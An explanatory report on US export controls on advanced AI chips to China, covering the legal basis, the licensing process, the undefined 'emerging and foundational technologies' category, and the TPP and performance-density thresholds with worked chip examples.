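# US export controls on advanced AI chips to China, and the difficulty of defining what is restricted

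## What the US controls on AI chips are and how they work

Since October 2022 the United States has required a government licence for sales to China of the most powerful computer chips for artificial intelligence (AI), and of much of the machinery that makes them. This is an export control, a law that requires government permission before listed goods, software or technical knowledge go to certain places, people or uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these controls. It has since extended them to advanced memory, to Chinese companies' operations abroad and, in November 2026, to large-scale remote use of chips in third countries. In January 2026 it relaxed them in one respect, opening a route for Chinese buyers to obtain some fairly advanced chips.

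### The chips and their makers

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic that trains and runs AI models. Nearly all of that arithmetic is multiplying and adding large tables of numbers. An ordinary computer's main processor has a modest number of powerful cores that work through varied instructions one after another, while an accelerator has thousands of simpler units that perform the same operation on different numbers at once. Most accelerators descend from the graphics processing unit (GPU), because drawing video game images also involves repeating the same operations on many numbers at once.

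Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, as it processes an enormous body of text or images. A rough calculation shows why this takes thousands of chips. If training takes 10²⁶ operations and each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a plausible working rate for the H200 accelerator from the US company Nvidia, one chip would need 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds, or almost 8,000 years. Thirty thousand chips would finish in a little over three months if they could divide the work without loss. In practice, the chips must constantly exchange results, so the speed of the links between them matters as well as the speed of each chip.

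Running a model takes far less arithmetic than training it, but the model has to fit in memory. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a single copy of the model needs at least fifteen chips, and a service with millions of users needs many copies. Companies and countries therefore acquire chips by the thousand to build up compute, the usual word for the computing power available for training or running models.

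Advanced AI chips are made by companies in several countries. Nvidia and its US rival Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) design them but own no factories. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) fabricates them in Taiwan. The high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory placed beside the processor to feed it data quickly, comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. TSMC depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML, the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet equipment that prints the finest circuit patterns. China has its own chip designers, the best known being Huawei with its Ascend series, and its own leading chip manufacturer, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC). The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, reports that Huawei also used other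 design firms as fronts to have Ascend chips made at TSMC. Because the typical American AI chip is made in Taiwan, a US law that covered only exports from the United States would miss most of this trade.

### From the statute to the licence

The legal basis for the controls is the Export Control Reform Act, which the President signed in August 2018. The previous statute, from 1979, had not been in effect for most of two decades. The law firm Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* explains that presidents kept the regulations in force by executive order under emergency powers. The new Act gave them a permanent legal basis. It covers dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. Weapons come under the Arms Export Control Act, one of several other statutes listed in Fergusson and Kerr (2021), *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control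 Reform Act*. BIS carries out the 2018 Act through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

Those rules work by classification. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a Commerce Control List, which gives each entry a five-character Export Control Classification Number. Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090. The 3 stands for electronics, the A for finished equipment and components rather than software or know-how, and the last three digits identify the entry. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) created this entry, along with 4A090 for computers and circuit boards that contain such chips. A chip is classified under 3A090 based on its performance, measured chiefly by total processing performance (TPP).

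Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the destination and on the one or more reasons for control attached to the item's classification. For AI chips, the main reason is "regional stability", which triggers a licence requirement for China. China includes Hong Kong in this context, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster. China belongs to Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries.

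An exporter that needs a licence will not necessarily be refused one. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) judges applications under a licence review policy, which can differ for the same chip. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the licence requirement for AI chips to several dozen countries beyond China. The rule adopted a presumption of approval for most of the newly covered countries and kept a presumption of denial for Macau, Country Group D:5 and companies headquartered there. BIS made clear in 2023 that it could still approve a particular case under a presumption of denial, but some lawyers regard that presumption as "effectively barring" exports, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). Between the two is case-by-case review, which carries no presumption of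 approval or denial.

The Departments of Defense, State and Energy also take part in licensing decisions. When they disagree, the dispute goes to a committee that BIS chairs. According to the Congressional Research Service, this gives BIS much influence over the outcome.

Other controls depend on the buyer or the use. The Entity List names foreign companies and people whom the US government considers involved, or at risk of becoming involved, in activities against US security or foreign policy. Exporters need a licence to sell these parties many goods that they could otherwise ship freely, and each listing has its own policy for reviewing licence applications. For SMIC, BIS has restricted technology for making chips at 10 nanometres and below, while judging applications for older generations case by case. End-use controls depend on what an item will be used for, whatever its destination.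 They usually apply when the exporter knows of the forbidden use or has reason to know, so BIS publishes "red flags", warning signs in a transaction that an exporter may not ignore.

The foreign direct product rule extends US control to goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment, such as chips from a Taiwanese factory. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first applied the rule to chips for Huawei in 2020, and in October 2022 it added versions for advanced computing and supercomputers. BIS explained in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) that each version applies to a particular combination of items, destinations, users or uses, and that none covers everything made with American tools. The rules still reach very widely in practice because advanced chip factories everywhere rely on some American tools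 or software. Under a separate test, US controls also cover foreign goods that contain more than a set share of controlled US parts.

### One shipment

Suppose a US company wants to sell 2,000 H200-class chips to an internet firm in Shanghai. TSMC has made the chips, and they are still in Taiwan.

The seller's lawyers first check whether the chips are subject to US jurisdiction. The chips have never been in the United States, but the foreign direct product rule covers them because of how TSMC made them and where they are going. The lawyers then classify the product under 3A090 if the chips are sold on their own, or 4A090 if the seller has already mounted them in servers. Because the product falls under one of these entries and is going to China, the seller needs a licence. The lawyers then check whether the Shanghai firm, the distributor or anyone else in the transaction is on the Entity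 List or is a military user.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) now allows case-by-case review for chips of this class only if they are shipped from the United States. An application to send them straight from Taiwan to Shanghai would face a presumption of denial, so the seller plans to bring them to the United States first.

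The seller's application must include certifications. The seller has to show that the sale will not delay US customers' orders or take factory capacity away from them. Its total exports of the model to China and Macau must be no more than half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States, measured by processing power. If it has delivered 400,000 of these chips at home, the ceiling is 200,000. It must also describe how the Shanghai firm will guard the building and screen its own customers, and name certain remote users who will rent time on the chips. If the application lacks these certifications, or a commitment to supply them before export, it is reviewed under the presumption of denial. Otherwise, BIS and the other departments decide on the merits.

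If the application is approved, the seller owes a 25 per cent import tariff when the chips arrive in the United States. The tariff is imposed under a 1962 trade law and is separate from the BIS rule. The 2018 Act forbids any fee "in connection with" a licence application, and the Congressional Research Service considers it debatable whether a tariff on chips imported only for re-export complies with that ban. An independent American laboratory then tests a sample from the shipment to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the application stated. The chips may leave for China only after this test, and they may still be held up there. The Congressional Research Service reports that by November 2026 an estimated 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting the Chinese government's approval of their purchase.

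A seller that doesn't comply risks a civil penalty of up to twice the value of the goods. In February 2026 the US chip-equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million, the statutory maximum, over 56 unlicensed shipments to SMIC worth about $126 million.

### The main rules since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has rewritten these controls often, and not always in the same direction. The sharpest reversal concerned its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last days. The rule would have sorted all countries into three tiers, with free access for the United States and 18 partners, limits on total computing power for most other countries, and a presumption of denial for China, Russia and North Korea. The Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies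 had to comply, that it would withdraw the rule, but did not formally do so until November 2026. A less noticed BIS rule from January 2025, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), survived. It covers the checks that chip factories and packaging firms make on their customers.

| Date | Main change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | First China-wide licence requirement for advanced AI chips and for certain chipmaking tools |
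| October 2023 | New performance limits; more countries; companies with headquarters in China covered wherever they operate |
| December 2024 | Controls on HBM and more chipmaking tools; wider foreign direct product rules; 140 additions to the Entity List |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule (never enforced); customer checks for chip factories and packagers |
| May 2025 | Announcement that BIS would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule; guidance on diversion, AI training and Huawei's Ascend chips |
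| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for H200-class chips exported from the United States to China |
| November 2026 | Licences for data centres that give Chinese companies large-scale remote access; five more countries; AI Diffusion Rule rescinded |

The May 2025 entry is a notice with guidance, not a regulation. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) lists the accompanying documents, including one on Chinese advanced chips. In that document, BIS warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere risked violating US law because Huawei had probably developed them in breach of the controls.

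### The reasons BIS has given

BIS gave its fullest statement of the reasons for the controls with the first rule, in October 2022. It wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, planning and logistics, and to improve autonomous systems for radar, signals intelligence and jamming. It said China was also using it to design and test nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, which depends on heavy simulation, and to surveil Chinese citizens without regard for human rights. As evidence, it cited Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, including four that it linked to supercomputers believed to be used for nuclear explosive work.

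These are grounds for keeping chips from weapons laboratories and police agencies. To justify a licence requirement for the whole country, BIS also cited "military-civil fusion", the Chinese policy of removing barriers between civilian industry and the armed forces. BIS argued that because of this policy, an American supplier often cannot tell which products will end up in a restricted use, so a control that depends on the supplier's knowledge catches too little. Much of the later system of controls depends on this claim. If officials could reliably tell civilian buyers from military ones, the older method of listing dangerous buyers might have been enough.

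Later rules gave further reasons for the controls. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put more weight on AI models, which China could train on such chips and use to improve weapons. In December 2024 BIS warned that models running on hardware with high-bandwidth memory could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction and could support powerful cyberattacks. It also treated a self-sufficient Chinese chip industry as a security problem in its own right, since Chinese leaders regard such an industry as a means to a world-class military. When the controls were relaxed in January 2026, the concern shifted to American technological leadership and enough chips for American customers. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) returned to weapons and espionage and added disinformation, but exempted the recommendation systems of online shops and social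 networks, which it judged to pose no comparable threat.

That exemption illustrates a problem with the controls as a whole. Their stated purpose is to prevent dangerous uses, but the same chip can simulate a warhead or rank videos. BIS therefore has to base its rules on properties that an exporter can check, such as a chip's processing speed or the address of a parent company, so the rules restrict some harmless trade and miss some that is harmful.

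China's government has an interest in where those lines fall and has bargained over them. John Larkin, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, observed in 2025 that the two sides could agree on particular chips, but had so far done so only deal by deal, without a broader change of policy (Larkin, in *Escalate or Stabilize*). A lasting agreement would need a negotiated boundary, meaning a limit that both governments accept and that lets them tell restricted technology from unrestricted technology. What exactly does the United States restrict, and could the two governments ever agree on it?

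## "Emerging and foundational technologies": a category left undefined

Section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 orders the government to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that matter to national security and to control their export, but Congress didn't define either adjective. BIS spent more than three years looking for definitions and gave up in May 2022. Five months later, it issued its first controls on AI chips without using Section 1758.

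### What Section 1758 requires

The provision grew out of a dispute about investment. In 2018 Congress was rewriting the powers of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments that reviews foreign purchases of American companies. The bill as introduced would have let CFIUS also review some American investments abroad, such as joint ventures that hand over know-how. According to Akin Gump, Congress dropped the idea because CFIUS would have had to examine many harmless ventures, while a company could still have passed on the same know-how through an ordinary sale. Congress instead told the export control agencies to look harder for technologies worth controlling, however they were transferred.

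Under the text in the U.S. Code's *Requirements to Identify and Control the Export of Emerging and Foundational Technologies* (2023), the President must lead a regular process across government departments to identify these technologies. They must be "essential to the national security of the United States" and must not already count as critical technologies under other controls. The departments must take account of three things:

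- how far the technology is being developed in foreign countries;
- what export controls may do to its development in the United States;
- how effective the controls would be in limiting its spread abroad.

The process must include public notice and a chance to comment. Once the departments identify a technology, Commerce must control it and at least require a licence for exports to countries under a US embargo. Arms embargoes count, so this minimum covers China. Akin Gump notes that finished goods sold to regular customers are excepted because Congress was mainly worried about know-how that would let a foreign recipient make critical items itself.

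None of this helps decide whether a technology is emerging or foundational. The three factors concern the drawbacks and benefits of a control and set no thresholds. The departments must consider foreign availability, for example, but may still control something that foreign firms already sell. The only real test left is whether a technology is "essential to the national security". Akin Gump read "essential" as ruling out controls for purely economic reasons, but conceded that an administration has wide discretion over what counts as a security concern.

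BIS also had the necessary powers already. Since 2012 it had been able to place temporary controls on previously uncontrolled items, which it described at the time as "typically emerging technologies". Section 1758 required BIS to use that power and set standards for doing so.

### The search for a definition

BIS began by asking for public comment. Its *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies*, published in November 2018, listed fourteen fields, from biotechnology and hypersonics to functional textiles, in which BIS hoped to find specific technologies to control. The AI entry had eleven examples, including speech recognition, game playing, deepfakes and "AI chipsets". BIS gave companies thirty days to respond, and its first question was how to define emerging technology. A translation software company could learn from the notice that its field was under review, but not what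 would make one of its products subject to control.

In August 2020, BIS published the companion notice, *Identification and Review of Controls for Certain Foundational Technologies*, and again asked for a definition. The agency described goods already in use that might need stricter controls because a current or potential application threatened the United States. It listed chipmaking equipment, lasers, sensors and underwater systems as possible examples, and suggested that illegal attempts to buy an item could be evidence of foreign dependence on it.

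Lawyers tried to infer a definition. Morrison Foerster's *Commerce Department Plan to Nix "Emerging" and "Foundational" Technologies Distinction* describes an apparent working rule under which emerging technologies had no classification on the Commerce Control List and foundational ones had a classification but perhaps needed tighter control. The rule doesn't quite fit the 2020 notice, since BIS also proposed to look for foundational technologies among "EAR99" goods, which are subject to its regulations but have no entry on the list.

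BIS's attempt to separate emerging from foundational technologies ended with *Commerce Control List* (2022), a proposal to control four marine toxins. The agency explained that the toxins occur in nature, so they could hardly count as emerging, though they might be foundational. But new methods of synthesis had made them easier to isolate and purify, and therefore easier to use in weapons, and those methods did seem to be an emerging technology. BIS added that, more generally, one manufacturer may already be using a technology and making small improvements to it while its competitors are still developing it. The technology is then foundational for the first company and emerging for the others.

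BIS concluded that sorting technologies into "emerging" and "foundational" had sometimes delayed controls. Because the Act neither defines the two terms nor treats them differently, the agency decided to use only the term "Section 1758 technologies" from then on.

Dropping the distinction between "emerging" and "foundational" technologies is hard to fault as a reading of the Act, since the distinction had no legal effect. But the new term, "Section 1758 technology", means only whatever the government has identified under Section 1758, so exporters can't use it to predict what the government will identify next.

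### What BIS has controlled under the section

In late November 2026, the official tally on BIS's *Emerging Technology Division* web page showed 46 controls that the United States had agreed with other governments and one that it had imposed alone.

| Date | Technologies | Number |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Microwave transistors; software that restores computers after an electromagnetic pulse; post-quantum cryptography; underwater acoustic systems; space launch vehicles and spacecraft | 5 |
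| January 2020 | Software for training neural networks to analyse geospatial imagery (US only; expired January 2023) | 1 |
| June 2020 | 24 precursor chemicals; single-use cultivation chambers | 25 |
| October 2020 | Hybrid machine tools; software for lithography masks; wafer-polishing technology; tools for extracting data from locked devices; police monitoring software; sub-orbital craft | 6 |
| October 2021 | Software for machines that assemble genetic material | 1 |
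| August 2022 | Chip design software; gallium oxide and diamond substrates; pressure gain combustion | 4 |
| January 2023 | Four marine toxins | 4 |
| December 2024 | Automated peptide synthesizers | 1 |

The total of 47 counts controls of very different scope. Each of the 24 chemicals counts as one control, but so does a single entry for space launch vehicles, spacecraft and their ground equipment. It has also not always been clear which controls count as emerging technologies. Williams Mullen's *Developments in Export Controls on "Emerging" and "Foundational" Technologies*, a law firm's account from 2020, treats the June 2020 additions as the first emerging technologies and says BIS had not designated the imagery software as one. BIS's own page includes that software and five controls from 2019.

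BIS has not added controls any faster since it dropped the distinction. Morrison Foerster counted 38 controls up to May 2022, and the page lists nine since then, the last in December 2024. Apart from the batch of chemicals, BIS added fourteen controls in roughly the first four years and nine in the next four and a half.

The imagery software was the only AI-specific entry, and it lapsed after the United States failed to win agreement in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of governments that coordinates controls on arms and dual-use goods. The same BIS page still reproduces a broad list of fourteen "critical and emerging technologies" from an August 2026 White House strategy, including semiconductors and "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI. Agencies can evidently agree on fields, but they have found it much harder to turn a field into an entry that an exporter can apply.

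### Complaints from Congress and industry

Members of Congress thought BIS was too slow. Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Schumer wrote to the Commerce Secretary to ask why so little had happened. In June 2021 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, accused BIS of failing to carry out its responsibilities. BIS had still not named any foundational technologies by the time of the 2022 change, which Representative Michael McCaul opposed because he feared that these technologies would now escape control. He thought BIS was going back on a bargain in which Congress had given up the review of outbound joint ventures in return for BIS identifying emerging and foundational technologies.

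Companies were concerned instead about the lack of clear guidance on what would qualify, according to a legal commentary on JD Supra (2022). Some had asked for specific parameters for foundational technologies, but BIS replied that the ones they proposed did not meaningfully separate foundational technologies from emerging ones. BIS (2022) defended the single label in August 2022, saying that it "maximizes BIS's flexibility and effectiveness".

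That defence answers neither group well. In the May 2022 proposal, BIS predicted that the change would bring more timely controls, but the count does not support that prediction. Giving the regulator more flexibility also gives companies less warning. McCaul's fear is harder to assess because BIS no longer says which technologies are foundational. The chipmaking equipment it gave as an example in 2020 has never appeared on the Section 1758 list, though BIS controlled some of it by another route in October 2022.

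### Too early or too late

Part of the delay may lie in the task itself. The case for this comes from Eric Hirschhorn, in *Export Controls on Emerging and Foundational Technologies*, who headed BIS from 2010 to 2017. He suggested that Congress had ordered the creation of something close to a "null set", a category with nothing in it. His argument can be laid out in five premises:

1. An export control must tell people clearly what they may not ship. Hirschhorn bases this on the constitutional requirement of fair notice and quotes the Supreme Court's 2019 statement that "a vague law is no law at all".
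2. To write a clear control, officials need particular applications and technical parameters. A ban on sending "any artificial intelligence technology" to China would leave exporters, investigators and juries guessing.
3. An emerging technology does not yet have settled applications, so officials have no parameters to write down.
4. A control keeps an item from a country only if that country can't readily buy it elsewhere.
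5. By the time a technology is foundational, its uses are well known and companies in several countries sell it.

If all five hold, officials can't yet control an emerging technology and can no longer usefully control a foundational one. But that leaves the category empty only if technologies go straight from being too vague to describe to being available everywhere, with no period in which they are both specific and scarce.

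Hirschhorn doesn't assume this, and his solution depends on such a period existing. Officials should follow emerging technologies closely and look for uses that could give an adversary a military or intelligence advantage. They should control those uses as they become concrete, with allies if at all possible. The time they have will vary greatly. The most advanced chips stay scarce for years because few factories can make them, whereas a published algorithm can spread in a day.

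Two of the premises are also weaker than they look. Fair notice doesn't always require a general rule, because Section 1758 allows interim controls, including a notice to a single company that it needs a licence. Such a notice can be clear about one product, but it doesn't cover a competitor that BIS hasn't heard of. Hirschhorn also warned that China would turn to other sellers, as Huawei had begun to do, and that tight American controls had already strengthened foreign rivals in machine tools, commercial space and thermal imaging. But the foreign direct product rule lets BIS restrict some of those other sellers, so foreign availability partly depends on how far the United States is willing to extend its own law.

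Controlling applications as they become concrete is still the best available answer, and BIS has mostly done this under Section 1758. Hirschhorn doubted that the new mandate would produce controls very different from those of the existing system, and all but one of the 47 entries came through multilateral groups that the United States already belonged to. The law firm Linklaters' *"Emerging and Foundational Technologies" Update* observes that BIS might have been able to impose some of these controls without Section 1758, though the section sometimes helped it fill gaps or act sooner.

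The approach works well for a toxin or a program that prepares lithography masks, where the dangerous use is tied to a recognisable item. It works less well for a general-purpose technology. An AI model that plans deliveries may also be able to plan an attack without modification, which would leave officials with no separate application to list.

### Three items tested against the category

Design software for advanced transistors is the item that fits best. A transistor is a tiny switch. In the gate-all-around type, the electrode that works the switch surrounds the channel carrying the current, which improves control over the current. According to BIS's *Implementation of Certain 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions on Four Section 1758 Technologies* (2022), this structure is key to making chips of the 3-nanometre generation and below, and allows faster, radiation-hardened chips that would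 be useful in military satellites. Engineers design such chips with software that turns a description of how signals move through a circuit into the layout a factory needs.

BIS controlled software "specially designed" both for developing circuits with these transistors and for either carrying out that conversion or optimising power or timing. It helped that Wassenaar members had agreed to the control, that it named one kind of software, and that it came when the structure was still new enough for BIS to cite the first test chip.

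Even so, BIS could not say exactly which programs the control covered. It explained that design software isn't divided up by type of chip. Some programs have features that suit the new transistors particularly well, but because those features may be proprietary, it can be hard to tell whether a program was "specially designed" for those transistors. BIS delayed the control for 60 days and asked industry which features mattered. The old distinction between emerging and foundational technologies would not have helped either, since the transistor was new but the design software was based on a long-established kind of tool.

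AI accelerators are not on the Section 1758 list, although they look like an equally strong candidate. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had named "AI chipsets" in 2018, and it justified its October 2022 controls by the chips' military uses. In the October 2022 rule, BIS said it would not publish its new controls on chipmaking equipment as a Section 1758 rule, which would have included a notice and comment period, because of the urgent need to counter China's actions. It controlled the chips on the same ground of regional stability, under the general authority of the 2018 Act, and invited comments only after issuing the rule.

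Urgency may not be the whole explanation. Two months earlier, BIS had put three Section 1758 controls into effect on the day it published them. However, members of the Wassenaar Arrangement had already agreed to those controls, while the United States imposed the October controls on its own.

Because BIS did not base the chip controls on Section 1758, defining "emerging" would not change which AI chips are controlled. Critics who say the controls rest on an undefined term would need to identify one outside that section.

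It also means that BIS did not have to go through the Section 1758 process and apply its three factors to the chips. Congress had asked officials to weigh foreign development, harm to American research and likely effectiveness before identifying a technology, and all three are central to the dispute over these controls. BIS can still consider them under the general route.

The section's minimum licence requirement for arms-embargoed countries does not bind BIS here either, so in principle a future administration could end the licence requirement for AI chips despite that provision. This may make little practical difference for finished chips, because of the exception for goods sold to regular customers. It would matter more for the know-how needed to make them.

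In January 2025, BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* created a classification, 4E091, for AI model weights. Weights are a model's trained parameters, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. According to the law firm King & Spalding, the control excluded models whose weights are openly available and closed models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. It covered weights produced abroad on advanced chips made with US technology. The rule also added a warning sign for cloud companies that help train a covered model for customers from certain destinations.

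Here BIS did write a precise parameter for a technology that was still changing quickly. Training at that scale occupies tens of thousands of chips for months, so a developer would know whether it had reached the threshold. But the threshold measures the computation used in training, so a developer with a more efficient method could train an equally capable model and stay below it.

The exemption for open models creates a greater difficulty, because a developer could remove a closed model above the threshold from control by publishing its weights. The exemption was sensible, since a licence requirement achieves little once anyone can download the weights. But it meant that a model could quickly become unrestricted with no change in its capabilities. The period when it is neither too early nor too late to control a model's weights can therefore end whenever its developer decides to publish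 them.

Companies never had to comply with 4E091, the control on model weights. Morrison Foerster reports that it was removed when BIS formally rescinded the rule in November 2026. The official list of Section 1758 controls still includes the expired control on imagery software but has no entry for model weights, which suggests BIS never treated them as a Section 1758 technology.

### The effect on foreign investment

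The label also helps determine which foreign investments must be reported to CFIUS. The investment law passed alongside the Act in the 2018 bargain made filing compulsory for certain deals in which a foreigner invests in an American business that develops or makes "critical technologies" and exporting those technologies to the investor would need a licence. Anything controlled under Section 1758 counts as critical. A start-up that writes gate-all-around design software may therefore have to file before it takes Chinese money, even if it has never exported anything.

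So far the label seems to have added little. As BIS explained in its 2020 notice, goods on the Commerce Control List already count as critical technologies unless the only reasons for controlling them are anti-terrorism, crime control, short supply or a United Nations embargo. All 47 entries under Section 1758 are controlled for at least one other reason, such as national security or chemical and biological weapons, so they would have counted anyway. AI chips also count, because BIS controls them for regional stability, so investment in their designers is still subject to screening even though the chips are not on the Section 1758 list.

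The label would have mattered if BIS had gone ahead with foundational technologies. BIS had planned to look for them among goods with only anti-terrorism controls and goods not on the control list, which fall outside the definition of critical technologies. A broad designation would have subjected the makers of ordinary, widely sold equipment to both export licensing and investment screening.

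## Defining an AI chip by its performance

Under classification 3A090, an AI chip's status depends mainly on its total processing performance (TPP) and its performance density, not on whether it is an "emerging" technology. Anyone with the manufacturer's data sheet and the chip's size can calculate both figures.

### How the two figures work

TPP starts from multiply-accumulate, the step in which a chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The Bureau of Industry and Security counts how many trillions of these steps a chip can perform in a second and calls the result MacTOPS. The formula is then:

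TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the numbers multiplied

The formula multiplies by 2 because data sheets by convention count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. It multiplies by the bit length because chips work faster on shorter, less precise numbers. A processor that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers typically doubles its speed, and multiplying by the bit length cancels the gain. A chip that does 300 trillion operations a second at 16 bits and 600 trillion at 8 bits has a TPP of 4,800 at both lengths. If a chip's TPP differs between bit lengths, the highest figure counts.

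The speed in the formula is a theoretical maximum, which BIS takes to be the highest value the manufacturer publishes. It excludes any gain from "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips some multiplications by zero. Nvidia advertises 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second for the H200 with sparsity and 1,979 trillion without it. Only the lower figure counts, so the H200's TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832.

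The second formula relates this power to the silicon that provides it:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

A die is a single piece of silicon, and a finished chip may contain several. The applicable area includes only logic dies with "non-planar" transistors, which stand up from the silicon surface. Most manufacturers adopted these transistors with the 16/14-nanometre generation. Memory dies and older flat designs don't count, so a designer can't lower a chip's performance density by adding cheap silicon to the package.

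The thresholds, which date from October 2023, define two bands:

- 3A090.a covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92.
- 3A090.b covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

In 2023 BIS created a licence exception for the lower band, 3A090.b, that let exporters send data-centre chips in that band to China after notifying the agency in advance. Neither band covers a chip with a TPP below 4,800 if its maker did not design or market it for data centres.

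The table applies the formulas to seven chips, using manufacturers' figures where they exist. The Ascend figures and the densities marked "about" are based on outside estimates.

| Chip | Peak speed (trillion operations a second) | TPP | Performance density | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 624 at 8 bits | 4,992 | 6.0 | 2,039 | 3A090.a |
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 at 8 bits | 15,832 | 19.4 | 3,350 | 3A090.a |
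| Nvidia H20 | 296 at 8 bits | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4,000 | Neither |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 at 8 bits | 15,832 | 19.4 | 4,800 | 3A090.a |
| AMD MI325X | 2,615 at 8 bits | 20,919 | about 9 | 6,000 | 3A090.a |
| Nvidia B300 (Blackwell) | 14,000 at 4 bits | 56,000 | about 35 | 8,000 | 3A090.a |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 800 at 16 bits | about 12,800 | about 10 | 3,200 | 3A090.a |

The A100, released in 2020, was evidently the model for the upper band, since it exceeds the 4,800 limit by only 4 per cent and the density limit by only 2 per cent. The H100 and H200 score the same on both measures, although the H200 has much faster memory. No American company sells the Ascend, but its classification still matters because the same thresholds help determine which chips a Taiwanese factory may make for a Chinese designer.

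The B300's score depends heavily on the rule that the highest result counts. At 8 bits it does about 4,500 trillion operations a second, which would give a TPP of 36,000. At 4 bits it runs about three times as fast, and halving the bit length cancels only part of that gain. The B300 is therefore 3.5 times as powerful as an H200 for a developer who can use 4-bit numbers, but 2.3 times as powerful for one who needs 8 bits.

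### How products followed the line

The first version of 3A090, in October 2022, covered a chip only if it met two conditions. Its processing power had to be at least 4,800, calculated in much the same way as TPP, and its external connections had to transfer a total of at least 600 gigabytes a second, counting both directions. The A100's transfer rate was exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

Nvidia responded with two chips for China. The A800 was an A100 with its links slowed from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second, and the H800 was an H100 with its links slowed from 900 to 400. Both kept the full AI processing power of the originals, though Nvidia also cut the H800's performance on the 64-bit arithmetic that scientific simulations use. Because the controls covered only chips that exceeded both limits, Nvidia could avoid them by staying under either one. It chose to slow the links, which weakened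 the chips less than cutting their AI processing power would have.

The 2022 text was also unclear about what counted as an "operation". Companies told the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that the industry had no consistent definition, and BIS agreed that the calculation was ambiguous. If a multiply-accumulate step counted as one operation instead of two, the A100 would score 2,496 and escape control altogether. The TPP formula of October 2023 resolved the ambiguity.

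BIS dropped the link test in the same revision, after concluding that some uncontrolled chips were nearly as good for training AI models as the controlled ones. It added performance density to stop buyers from getting the same computing power by combining more, smaller chips. If a designer divided the circuitry of an H100 among four separate chips, each would have a TPP of 3,958, which is under 4,800, but the same density as the H100, 19.4, so all four would remain in the upper band. The designer would have to divide it among ten chips to bring each below 1,600, where density no longer matters, and the buyer would then have ten times as many chips to connect.

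A designer who wants to avoid both bands can also lower the chip's performance density, but this is expensive. A chip with a TPP just under 4,800 would need about 3,000 square millimetres of silicon, more than three times the largest die that a lithography machine can print in one exposure. The requirement is much easier to meet below 2,400, and Nvidia gave the H20 a TPP of 2,368. The H20 uses the same large die as the H100 with most of the processing power switched off.

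The H20 was one of three such products Nvidia designed, each just below a different limit. The H20 is under the TPP limit of 2,400. The L20 has a TPP of 1,912 and a density of 3.14, under the density limit of 3.2. The L2 has a TPP of 1,544, under the TPP limit of 1,600.

Nvidia also adapted a gaming card to the performance limit. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024), a paper on Chinese firms' use of chips that were still legal to export, calculates a TPP of 5,284.8 for Nvidia's Ada generation of graphics processors. This figure matches the RTX 4090, a gaming card. The exclusion for chips outside data centres did not apply because the figure is over 4,800, so Nvidia released a slightly slower version for China, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700.

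In 2025 officials turned to memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read from and write to its memory. The H20 has 15 per cent of the H100's processing power but faster memory. In April the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, link bandwidth or a combination of the two. The thresholds in 3A090 did not change. Other chip designers learned of the test from Nvidia's disclosure to its investors, which did not define "combination".

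The January 2026 rule was the first to set a numerical limit on memory for deciding how BIS reviews applications for whole AI chips. To qualify for case-by-case review, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 gigabytes a second. DRAM is the ordinary type of working memory, and HBM is a fast variety of it. A chip that reaches either limit stays under the presumption of denial, so a designer can no longer gain by slowing one feature and keeping the other, as was possible under the 2022 test.

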